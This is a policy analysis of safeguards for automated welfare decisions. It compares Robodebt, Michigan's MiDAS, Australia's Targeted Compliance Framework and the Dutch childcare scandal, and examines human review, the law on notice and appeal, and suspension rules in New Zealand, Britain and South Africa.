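Defenders of human involvement could fairly say that these officials lacked what makes it useful. The officials did not know the reasons for the risk scores, and they believed that the law left them no choice about how much to reclaim. An official's involvement therefore protects people only if the official has the relevant facts, the power to reach a different result and a correct understanding of the law.

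Officials can share a misunderstanding of the law for decades. Services Australia and its predecessors used to spread a person's pay over more than one benefit fortnight when payslips did not show daily earnings. According to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025), this practice, called income apportionment, was often unlawful and may have affected 5.5 million debts. It differs from Robodebt's averaging of tax data. In 35% to 40% of the cases officials sampled, the person would have owed slightly more without apportionment. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to make the old calculations valid retrospectively. When a legislature changes the law in this way, an audit may reveal an error without leading to full repayment.

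Some safeguards, including Article 22 of the GDPR and New Zealand's ADM Standard, would not have applied to the Dutch scandal because they cover only decisions made without an official. Canada's directive also covers systems that help officials decide, so a similar rule would have covered the risk model. Testing the model for bias would probably have shown that nationality affected its scores. But testing would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which caused most of the financial damage.

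### How the safeguards compare

In three of the four cases (Robodebt, the Targeted Compliance Framework and the Dutch scandal), lawyers identified the legal problem well before the agency stopped, so more legal advice alone would have achieved little. The table is based on the assumption that whoever tests or audits the system is independent of the agency and can stop the system, and that the other safeguards work roughly as their supporters intend. Each entry begins with the most that the safeguard would probably have achieved.

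| Safeguard | Robodebt | MiDAS | Targeted Compliance Framework | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency follows its own standard | **Reveal.** Monitoring would show many debts shrinking on review, but the agency could accept the legal risk and continue. | **Reveal.** Monitoring would show how few findings survived an appeal. | **Little effect.** The agency believed that its software followed the law. | **Little effect.** A standard for automated decisions would not cover decisions by officials. |
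| The person gets notice, reasons, human review and an appeal | **Repair.** People with old payslips could clear their own debts, but the method continued. | **Prevent some.** People who saw the accusation in time could answer it before the finding. | **Repair.** An appeal could restore a payment, but few people would know about the missing discretion. | **Little effect before 2019.** The courts upheld the rule. |
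| Computers may not exercise discretion or judgement | **Little effect.** Dividing a year's income by 26 takes no judgement. | **Prevent some.** Fraud depends on intention, so staff would have to decide, and they also made many mistakes. | **Prevent.** The law required discretion, provided somebody noticed the new wording. | **No effect.** Officials already made the decisions. |
| Officials make every adverse decision | **Prevent.** Staff could obtain payslips, as they had before 2016, unless their instructions were to accept the average. | **Prevent some.** With staff involved, 44% of findings were still wrong. | **Prevent some.** Officials would have to consider the whole case, not only the excuse. | **No effect.** Officials already did this. |
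| Independent testers check the system before launch and after each change in the law | **Prevent.** Real payslips would contradict the averages. | **Prevent.** Even a small sample would contain mostly false findings. | **Prevent.** Comparing the program with the amended Act would expose the missing step. | **Reveal.** Tests could expose the use of nationality, but probably not the error in a rule that courts accepted. |
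| Independent auditors examine past decisions, and the agency must correct them | **Reveal and repair.** Auditors could find people who never appealed. | **Reveal and repair.** The state's own review found tens of thousands of errors, but only after years of harm. | **Reveal and repair.** Auditors could identify everyone affected without waiting for complaints. | **Repair.** Auditors might spot the disproportionate debts, but full repayment would probably have to wait for the courts or parliament. |

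## Whether human involvement corrects automated decisions

Staff took part in nearly 10,000 of Michigan's false fraud findings, and officials made every decision in the Dutch scandal. Yet many safeguards for automated decisions stop applying once an official is involved. Legislators seem to assume that the official will protect the claimant at least as well as those safeguards would. Whether that is true depends on how well people catch a computer's mistakes and on what the official has to do, which the law leaves vague.

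### How much involvement counts

New Zealand's test is whether human involvement was "substantial". The Ministry of Social Development does not define that word, but its *Automated Decision-Making Standard* (2026) defines a decision as "the action of choosing" between two or more options. An official who types a claimant's income into the system has chosen nothing, so the result should still count as automated. Deciding whether the claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline is a choice, so an official who does that has taken part in the decision, even if the software does everything else.

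The British test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Under the 2025 Act, anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. An official who accepts a fraud model's assessment of a claimant should therefore expect closer scrutiny than one who accepts a program's calculation of a date.

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The European data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision outside the article, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

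An official who scrolls through a list of 200 proposed suspensions and approves them all in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, which ought to fail all three tests. The result is less clear if she spends three minutes on each file, looks only at the facts the program used and reverses one suspension in 200. The agency can cite the low reversal rate as evidence that the program is accurate, while a claimant's lawyer can cite it as evidence of rubber-stamping. The rate alone can't show who is right, because nobody knows how many of the other 199 suspensions were wrong.

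### When a score is the decision

Sometimes one organisation runs the automated system and another employs the person who signs off the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline. It argued that it just supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

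According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the SCHUFA dispute was about whether a credit score counts as a decision. SCHUFA's computers plainly produced the score automatically, and the refusal of a loan is significant.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to a loan being refused "in almost all cases". The court also saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 if only the bank's final step counted as the decision.

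The same reasoning could help benefit claimants. If a city bought fraud scores from a company and its officials refused nearly everyone with a high score, the score would probably count as the decision, even if an official signed each refusal. But the court did not define "strongly", so it is unclear whether the same would apply if officials refused 60% of the people with high scores. The case also involved three parties, so an agency that calculates a score and passes it to its own staff could argue that the judgment does not apply to it, although it can avoid Article 22 just as easily as a bank can. The judgment does not bind British courts.

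### What an official's signature removes

Where the SCHUFA ruling does not apply, involving an official can leave a claimant worse off. If a program in Britain stops a payment because of a faulty calculation, the claimant has the four rights in Article 22C. But the claimant has only the ordinary rights of appeal if an official glances through the file and agrees with the calculation, and that counts as meaningful involvement.

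An agency may also find it cheaper to employ a few people to approve recommendations than to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

Huq's proposed remedy, the duty to make reasonable inquiries, comes from *Tameside*, an English public law case reported in 1977. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council dropped the plan, so it had to select pupils for the grammar schools before the next school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

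The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock explained that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage without them.

By the same logic, officials need some basis for relying on an AI recommendation, and Huq argues that they should inquire further the more heavily they rely on it. Suppose a council uses a fraud score to decide which disability payments to stop, and the developer built the score from data on first-time applicants for unemployment benefit. If nobody at the council has asked whether the score works for disabled people, the council has arguably repeated the education secretary's mistake.

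This argument is attractive partly because the duty belongs to the authority, so a claimant does not have to show that a junior caseworker should have audited a statistical model. If the authority's inquiries were inadequate, every decision that relied on the system is open to doubt.

The weakness is that the courts demand little. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the judges held that what to ask, and how far to pursue it, is mainly up to the authority. A court will intervene only if the missing information is so central that the decision is irrational without it, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A council with one report that its system is 98% accurate might well meet this standard, even if all the errors affected people who had recently moved house. Paul Craig, whose textbook on administrative law Huq discusses, suggests that courts might apply closer scrutiny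 when AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because what a rational official needs to know depends on how much the official relies on the machine. Courts could adopt Huq's approach more easily than Craig's, but it leaves claimants dependent on how generously each judge applies the standard.

In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal repeated that having the right information matters more the wider an authority's discretion is. Much of benefit law leaves little discretion, so the duty to inquire may be weakest for the decisions that agencies most often automate. It would add little in a case like Robodebt, where the method was unlawful whatever inquiries officials made. It is more useful for challenging risk scores and other estimates, which can be unreliable without misstating the law.

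Someone also has to bring the case. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, found that people often do not know that AI is being used in ways that affect them. A claimant whose letter carries an official's name has even less reason to suspect it. If she sues and wins, the court will normally send the decision back to the agency, which can then make the inquiries it should have made and refuse her again. So although the *Tameside* duty gives a careful agency good reason to test its system, it protects the claimant much less than Article 22C would.

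### Ben Green's critique

The legal gap would matter less if officials reliably corrected automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the requirement makes faulty algorithms look safe and lets agencies and developers blame front-line officials when something goes wrong.

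Green wanted an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before a democratic process approved either. This would reverse the usual burden of proof. He did not conclude that agencies should remove the officials, but an agency could no longer answer doubts about the software by citing their presence.

Some of the evidence came from an experiment he had published with Yiling Chen in 2019, in which people predicted how criminal defendants would behave. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Among defendants rated as high risk, the recommendations also affected black and white defendants differently.

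### Trusting the computer too much, or too little

When human reviewers fail to correct a wrong automated decision, one likely cause is automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct advice.

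The best-known experiments on the public sector found less automation bias than one might expect from Green's argument. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three studies in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those told it came from a human expert. The second study, with 904 people, added the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

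The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective trust. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the participants unusually alert to discrimination. If selective trust returns as memories of the scandal fade, it would be dangerous in a benefit office, because officials would approve suspensions without proper scrutiny for groups they already distrusted.

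*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. One group had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

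The warning made no difference to how far people followed the advice. Without AI, participants on average favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. But participants did not follow either system closely, choosing an applicant the AI rated two grades above the other only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than people without AI, although most would have earned more by following the advice. Their decisions thus took on some of the AI's bias while losing much of its accuracy. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

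Newer studies also find that people both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, so training may help. But both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate, when they were most needed.

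None of these participants was deciding a real benefit claim, which probably matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks like their own work. Of the nine that found it, five used online workers, who had no stake in the answers and could earn more by finishing quickly. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to check. This is encouraging about officials in general, though an official with a daily quota of files has much the same incentive to finish quickly as the online workers.

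Studies of judges are a more realistic test, and their results are mixed. *Man and machine* describes a field study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time but did not make significantly fewer mistakes about who would reoffend than judges without the tool. In other studies, judges often overrode algorithms, and a minority of them did better than the algorithm.

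*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the most hopeful result, from a randomised trial in child protection with a sample of 4,681. Some staff could see an algorithm's prediction while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The staff moved investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and simulations suggested that people and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial is weaker evidence about officials who are given a finished suspension to approve, because the child protection staff were making their own judgement with extra information.

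### Checking 100,000 decisions

Suppose a program makes 100,000 benefit decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. Officials check every decision. They catch 30% of the errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions. These rates are invented, but the rate of wrong reversals was higher than 1% in the experiments.

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| The program's errors | 2,000 | 1,400 |
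| Correct decisions that officials reversed | 0 | 980 |
| All wrong decisions | 2,000 | 2,380 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2.38% |

The officials have corrected 600 decisions and spoiled 980, so the total number of errors has gone up. They had so many more correct decisions than wrong ones in front of them that even a small rate of mistaken reversals outweighed their successes. In general, if the program's error rate is *e*, the share of errors that officials catch is *c*, and the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse is *r*, the check reduces the number of errors only if

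*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

If a program gets 2% of decisions wrong, and officials catch 30% of those errors but wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, they would correct 600 decisions in 100,000 and spoil 980. They would have to catch 49% of the errors to break even. With a 30% catch rate, they would help only if the program were wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. Human review is therefore most useful with a bad system. At the 85% error rate of Michigan's automated fraud findings, the same officials would correct 25,500 decisions in 100,000 and spoil 150, but they would still miss 59,500 errors.

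A simple count of errors ignores that some are worse than others. If the 100,000 decisions were all suspensions, the check would save 600 people from wrongly losing their income but continue 980 payments that should have stopped. Many people would accept that trade-off. If the decisions were all approvals, the check would stop 600 improper payments but deny benefits to 980 people entitled to them. This supports requiring an official for adverse decisions and leaving straightforward approvals to the program.

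The average catch rate also does not show which errors officials catch. They may notice a misplaced decimal point but miss every case in which the program misapplies the law, particularly if they learned the law from the same manual as the programmers. The officials who cancelled Australian job seekers' payments could not have caught 30% of the unlawful cancellations by being more attentive, because their procedure did not include the question they needed to consider.

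The number of errors corrected also depends on which cases officials check. At five minutes a file, checking all 100,000 decisions takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five people's work for a year. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 errors are among 10,000 claimants who did not reply to a letter. In the same hours, officials could spend 50 minutes on each of those cases and not check the other 90,000. If the extra time lets them catch 80% of the errors, they correct 1,200 decisions. They also wrongly reverse 1% of the 8,500 correct ones, which adds 85 errors. The total falls from 2,000 errors to 885. Part of this improvement comes from the choice of cases, and the rest depends on officials finding a larger share of errors when they have more time.

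### What an official needs

An official with five minutes can confirm that the system received no reply, but with 50 minutes she can also telephone the claimant, try a relative and look for returned post. The extra time helps mainly because she can find facts that the program did not have. If she sees only the program's data, she will usually reach the same result, and may be more confident in it than she should be.

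She also needs information about the program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, at the moment of decision, the person overseeing a system see its confidence, the main reasons for its output and its known limits. Stating the known limits of a rule-based system could be as simple as noting on the screen that it does not record hospital stays.

The official must be able to override the output and must know that she can. Australian staff who interview a disabled person but can't change the funding plan that a tool produces lack that power, however much time they take. Formal power may not be enough. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Officials who have heard that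 their agency expects to save money from suspensions might infer that they should not overturn them.

Officials should not be penalized for disagreeing with the program's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against judging overseers by how many cases they complete, because every override then counts against them.

Paperwork can have the same effect. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers assess benefit claims. A public register describes the caseworker as having the final say. A staff member at a civil society organisation pointed out that the register can't show caseworkers' working conditions. They might be short of time, and might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff whenever they depart from Avola's recommendation. This was a conjecture about one tool, but an agency can easily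 check whether its own officials have to explain themselves whenever they disagree with a recommendation but never when they agree. It could ask for reasons in a sample of both kinds of case.

An agency can also measure how well its officials catch errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases known to be wrong. The agency could also mix such cases into the ordinary workload, using invented claimants so that nobody loses money, and count how many the officials notice. It could add correct decisions too, and count how many the officials wrongly change. With those two figures and the program's error rate, it could do the calculation above for its own system. None of the three legal tests of human involvement requires this.

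## Whether notice and appeal protect people whose payments stop

If no official catches a wrong suspension before it takes effect, the claimant must find out about it, work out what went wrong and persuade somebody to correct it, usually with no income in the meantime. The US Supreme Court has considered twice whether a government may stop payments first and hear the claimant afterwards, and it gave different answers for different benefits.

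### Two answers from the Supreme Court

In the late 1960s, New York City could end a family's welfare on seven days' notice. The family could object in writing but could not put their case in person until after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled by five to three that this breached the constitutional guarantee of due process, and that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments. Justice William Brennan wrote that cutting off aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

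The hearing could be informal, but the city had to give its reasons in advance, let recipients speak and question hostile witnesses, and allow them to bring a lawyer at their own expense. Nobody who had made the original decision could judge the case. The Court thought written objections were unrealistic for people who could not write well or pay for help. It accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, and would probably never recover the money.

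Justice Hugo Black dissented because he expected that governments unable to stop payments quickly would investigate longer before starting them, so eligible people would wait longer for help. The same worry applies to automated benefits, because an agency is more willing to grant claims at once if it can easily correct mistakes later.

The second case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), concerned disability insurance. George Eldridge told officials on a questionnaire that his condition had not improved. They obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatrist, informed him that they thought his disability had ended, and invited him to respond. He disputed this by letter, and they stopped his benefit. He could have a hearing afterwards, although the final decision typically came more than a year after the payments stopped. The Court ruled by six to two that this was enough. Justice Lewis Powell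 weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

People did not have to be poor to receive disability insurance, and Powell considered medical reports more reliable than the disputed testimony common in welfare cases. Brennan, now in the minority, replied that the Eldridges had reportedly lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

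### The three factors when nobody replies

These rulings bind only American governments, but Powell's factors are useful for examining automated suspensions anywhere. Suppose a computer stops an income-tested benefit because the claimant has not answered a routine letter.

She has as much to lose as the families in *Goldberg*, since only people with little money qualify. In New Zealand, she may lose more than the benefit under review. The regulations class some payments as "universal review" benefits, and failing to answer one notice about any of these stops almost every payment the person receives. Someone could lose help with the rent along with their main benefit, and if they were evicted as a result, back pay would not get their home back.

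The risk of a wrong decision may also be high, because even a program that detects missing replies perfectly can stop payments to people who are still eligible. Eldridge answered his questionnaire, and officials had medical reports to consider. An agency that receives no reply has learned almost nothing about the claimant's eligibility, though it could argue that the claimant, like Eldridge, had a questionnaire and a chance to respond.

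A formal hearing would not help much, because someone too ill to open a letter is unlikely to attend. A phone call or a second letter sent another way would probably prevent more mistakes, and would cost far less.

The government must also consider what it would pay to ineligible people while staff made those calls. Suppose 1,000 people do not reply, 400 of them are still eligible, each receives $300 a week, and the checks take three weeks. If the agency keeps paying everyone, it gives $540,000 to the 600 ineligible people. If it suspends everyone, it withholds $360,000 from the 400 eligible people. On these figures, a simple count of dollars favours suspension.

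The count doesn't measure how much each dollar matters. A government can recover some of the overpayments and absorb the rest, but a family that is $900 short may miss the rent. The Court made the same judgement about welfare in *Goldberg*, and automation strengthens it by freeing officials to contact people who have not replied. The three factors therefore seem to favour a real attempt at contact before the money stops, though not a full hearing in every case.

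Even *Goldberg* does not solve the problem of people not responding to notices. Under the rules for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, a state must generally give ten days' notice and continue the benefit if the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect. Someone who does not see the notice in time to make the request loses this protection.

### A suspension in New Zealand, day by day

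The carer in hospital from earlier sections, here called Ana, is imaginary and receives the orphan's benefit for her niece. The dates in her case follow the rules in force since 1 July 2026 and assume that no exception applies to her.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Can Ana reach a person? | Is the benefit paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 2 July | The ministry sends its notice, 20 working days ahead | Yes, if she phones | Yes |
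| Monday 12 July | Ana goes into hospital without having seen the notice | Yes, but she does not know she needs to | Yes |
| Sunday 1 August | Her last day to answer or ask for more time | Yes, if she or a relative phones | Yes, until the end of the day |
| Monday 2 August | The system suspends the benefit | Nobody has to contact her | No |
| Monday 30 August | Ana comes home and phones the ministry | **This is her first contact with a person** | No |
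| Wednesday 1 September | She applies for a review of the suspension | Yes | No automatic right to payment |
| Wednesday 15 September | The result of the internal review is due | Yes | Only if the ministry restores it |
| Sunday 26 September | Her last day to answer the original questions | Yes | Only if the ministry restores it |
| Monday 27 September | If she has not answered, the ministry must cancel the benefit, with effect from the suspension | Yes | No |
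| Friday 15 October | The review committee's report is due | Yes, at the hearing before this date | Only if she wins |

The ministry must give the full 20 working days' notice for an annual review like Ana's. For medical certificates and children turning 18, it may give less if 20 days is not possible, as long as it writes as early as practicable.

For now, Ana has to feed her niece without four weeks of benefit payments. Her quickest remedy is to answer the original questions when she phones on 30 August. If nothing relevant has changed, the ministry must decide that she remains entitled to the benefit at the same rate. That suggests she should also receive the missing payments, although the section does not mention arrears.

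A longer stay in hospital would cost her much more. If she came home on 4 October, the ministry would already have cancelled the benefit, and she would have to apply again. Under section 311 of New Zealand's 2018 Act, a benefit generally starts no earlier than the date of the application. She would lose nine weeks of payments unless she overturned the cancellation or qualified for backdating, even though she had cared for the child or arranged the child's care throughout.

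Challenging the decision is slower. Work and Income's *Review of a decision* tells people to phone first, because staff may be able to fix the problem. If they can't, the claimant applies for an internal review and should get a letter within two weeks. If the ministry stands by the decision, the case goes to a Benefits Review Committee, which has two Work and Income staff members and one community representative. The claimant can go to the independent Social Security Appeal Authority only after the committee has decided. The Authority has the same powers over the case as the ministry had.

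The ministry aims for the committee to report within 32 working days of the request, but it often misses its targets, according to *Challenging Work and Income decisions*, a guide from Community Law, a network of free legal centres. Even if the ministry met the target, Ana would have gone nearly 11 weeks without the benefit. Work and Income does not promise to pay people while they wait, and sections 390 to 415 of the Act, which cover reviews and appeals, do not make payments continue automatically.

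A person who asks for a review must still answer the ministry's questions to avoid cancellation, because the rule makes no exception for someone with a challenge under way. If Ana applied for a review and waited for the result without answering, she could lose the benefit altogether on 27 September.

Ana might not win anyway. The ADM Standard guarantees her a human reviewer with real powers, but the Act requires suspension when no answer arrives. It allows an extension only if the claimant makes contact before the deadline. Even a careful and sympathetic committee could conclude that the computer had applied the law correctly. Her best hope would be to show that the ministry had not sent the notice properly or had overlooked an exception.

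The same Act lets a committee accept a late application for review if there is a good and sufficient reason, and Work and Income's first example of such a reason is being unwell. So illness can excuse Ana for challenging the suspension late, but not for missing the deadline that caused it. The Act also lets the ministry skip the review entirely if its own system is disrupted before the notice is due.

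The rules on medical certificates are even more generous. Under section 205F of the bill New Zealand's Parliament passed in 2026, some people who were in hospital or residential care can ask for up to 40 more working days after their benefit has stopped. If the ministry agrees, it must resume the payments from the date of the suspension. Ana needs this protection, but it covers only people on the long-term hospital rate or certain care subsidies, and only for medical reviews. Still, it shows that a legislature can write such a rule for an automated system.

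### Deadlines in Britain

How much notice claimants get, and what happens if they don't respond, varies even within Britain. The Department for Work and Pensions' guidance, *Suspending Universal Credit*, usually gives claimants 14 days to provide information. Scotland runs its own disability benefits, and Social Security Scotland's *ADP Decision Making Guidance Suspensions* (2025) gives people on Adult Disability Payment at least 28 days.

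| | Time to answer | If no answer arrives | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, annual review | At least 20 working days | The ministry must suspend | Cancellation after eight weeks |
| Universal Credit | 14 days, or longer in some cases | The department suspends | The claim closes after one calendar month |
| Scotland, Adult Disability Payment | At least 28 days, which staff may extend | The agency may suspend | A right to have the suspension reviewed |

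The word "may" in the Scottish rule would help someone like Ana, because the official can keep paying while trying to find out what has happened. The Scottish Parliament's *Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018* also requires regulations to give people a right to have a suspension reviewed, under the heading "Safeguards". Social Security Scotland's *Reviewing a decision to suspend payments* allows staff 31 days to complete the review, which is a long time to wait. It requires them to give reasons and to check both whether the suspension was lawful and whether it may lawfully continue. The second check matters because a suspension that was justified when it began can become unjustified a week later, when the missing form arrives.

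People can go without payments for months even after they answer the department's questions. *Risky business*, from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes a woman whose Universal Credit the department suspended over a doubt about her right to reside in Britain during an earlier period. It did not ask her for information until six weeks later. She replied within days, but six months on she was still without payments, although she had asked for updates more than 30 times and involved her MP. The department told CPAG that it had no data on how long suspensions last on average, so it can hardly know whether its reviews are fast enough.

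### What a usable notice contains

An Idaho case shows how an uninformative notice can make an appeal almost worthless. The state used a formula to set Medicaid care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many of those budgets fell in 2011. The notices gave the new figure, but recipients could not tell from them why it had changed, and the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret.

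In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeal court agreed in 2015 that these notices were probably inadequate, and left in place an order that stopped the state from using them to cut the budgets. Without the reasons for a cut, people could not know whether to dispute an answer on an assessment form, the arithmetic or the formula. The following year the trial judge held that the formula, which the state had built from unreliable records, produced arbitrary results. A proper explanation might have exposed this problem much sooner. The EU court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet* would now require a similar explanation in Europe, at least on request.

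New Zealand's notice of an annual review need not tell claimants everything they need to know. Under section 310J of the New Zealand Parliament's 2026 bill, the ministry must list its questions, give the deadline and warn that payments will stop if no answer arrives. It need not say that cancellation follows after eight weeks, which reasons justify more time or whom to call. The *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025*, in force from March to June 2026, required the notice to mention exceptions, exemptions and extensions, whereas section 310J refers only to an extended deadline. The ministry can put more in its letters than the law requires, and Work and Income has promised to tell clients when it has used automation to make a decision that affects them.

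A usable warning would include:

- which payments will stop, on what date, and how much money that is
- every question the person must answer, and how to answer by phone, by post or online
- the fact that a computer will stop the payments without anyone checking why there was no reply
- the phone number of someone who can allow more time, with examples of good reasons
- an invitation for a relative or advocate to call if the person can't
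- the later date on which the suspension becomes a cancellation
- how to challenge the decision, and whether payments continue during the challenge.

If the payments stop, the agency should write again with the specific reason. "We did not receive an answer to our letter of 2 July" is more useful than "You did not complete your review", because Ana would learn from it that the agency had sent a letter.

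Automation can help people get proper notice of decisions. Community Law advises people to ask for every decision in writing, because they can't challenge a decision without a written copy. Staff also sometimes tell people that they are not eligible without formally declining them. A program can produce a dated letter every time and record whether anybody has opened a message in an online account. Michigan's agency sent fraud accusations to accounts that people had stopped using, and a rule against penalising anyone for an unopened message would have prevented some of the damage.

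### An appeal that repeats the computer's check

An appeal that uses the same data as the first decision does little to help people, even if they receive a clear notice and reply promptly. This was one of the complaints about South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020 and pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no other means.

The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by legal scholar Mark Gaffley. Regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and searched government databases for other income, and the regulations treated its results as final in many cases.

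Money entering a bank account could count as income, even if it was a loan or belonged to somebody else. Suppose a woman's sister sends her R1,000 to buy medicine for their mother. The system correctly detects the deposit but wrongly treats it as income, and refuses the grant even though the woman is no better off.

The claimant could appeal only online. The appeal largely repeated the original checks, and she could not submit new evidence, such as a message from her sister explaining the payment. A human reviewer who could not consider new evidence would not have been able to help her either.

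The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security, and also ruled against the bar on new evidence in appeals. The court objected to relying on automated checks when they wrongly excluded people and gave them no proper way to respond, but it did not hold that such checks are always unlawful.

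The number of recipients had fallen from about 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. The government also tightened the income test that year, so the difference doesn't show how many people were wrongly refused. But a fall that large should have prompted somebody to check a sample of the people refused.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, so the High Court's ruling did not by itself give anyone a grant. The applicants had started the case in July 2023, so someone who was refused the grant that month could have waited more than three years just for the appeal hearing.

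### How many people challenge decisions, and how many win

Britain publishes unusually good figures for Personal Independence Payment, its main disability benefit for working-age adults. By late 2023, claimants had appealed about 8% of the initial decisions that followed an assessment, and tribunals had overturned about 4% of all such decisions. Claimants won roughly two-thirds of the appeals that reached a hearing. Officials made these decisions, so the figures are not evidence about automated ones, but they show how few people appeal even when most appeals that reach a hearing succeed.

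New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development does not have comparable figures for automated decisions. When asked how many complaints it had received about them, it replied that it does not sort complaints by topic and would have to read every one. Its *Official Information Act request* (2025) adds that the teams responsible for automation knew of no complaints, but that the ministry could not be certain there were none. Without sorting complaints by program, an agency will struggle to notice when one program is causing most of them.

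People often use the success rate of appeals as an estimate of how many decisions are wrong. It can't serve that purpose when few people appeal. Suppose a program suspends 10,000 people, 100 appeal and 70 win. If nobody else had a good case, the program made 70 mistakes, an error rate of 0.7%. If everybody who did not appeal had a good case, it made 9,970, an error rate of 99.7%. In general, if *a* is the share of decisions that people appeal and *s* is the share of appeals that succeed, the error rate lies somewhere between

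*a* × *s* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *s*)

This assumes that the tribunal is always right. The range is very wide because the success rate covers only people who appealed. Some people did not appeal because they knew the decision was correct. Others did not understand the letter, were too ill to act, or gave up.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Mathews*, where the parties cited reversal rates for the same system that ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants had taken to a hearing. Powell added that claimants could submit new evidence at each stage. A reversal might therefore mean only that the second official knew more than the first, not that the first had made a mistake on the evidence available. The distinction is unimportant to a claimant who has lost her income, but it matters a good deal to an agency trying to repair its system. A reversal based on new evidence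 suggests that the agency asked poor questions, while a reversal on the same evidence suggests a faulty rule.

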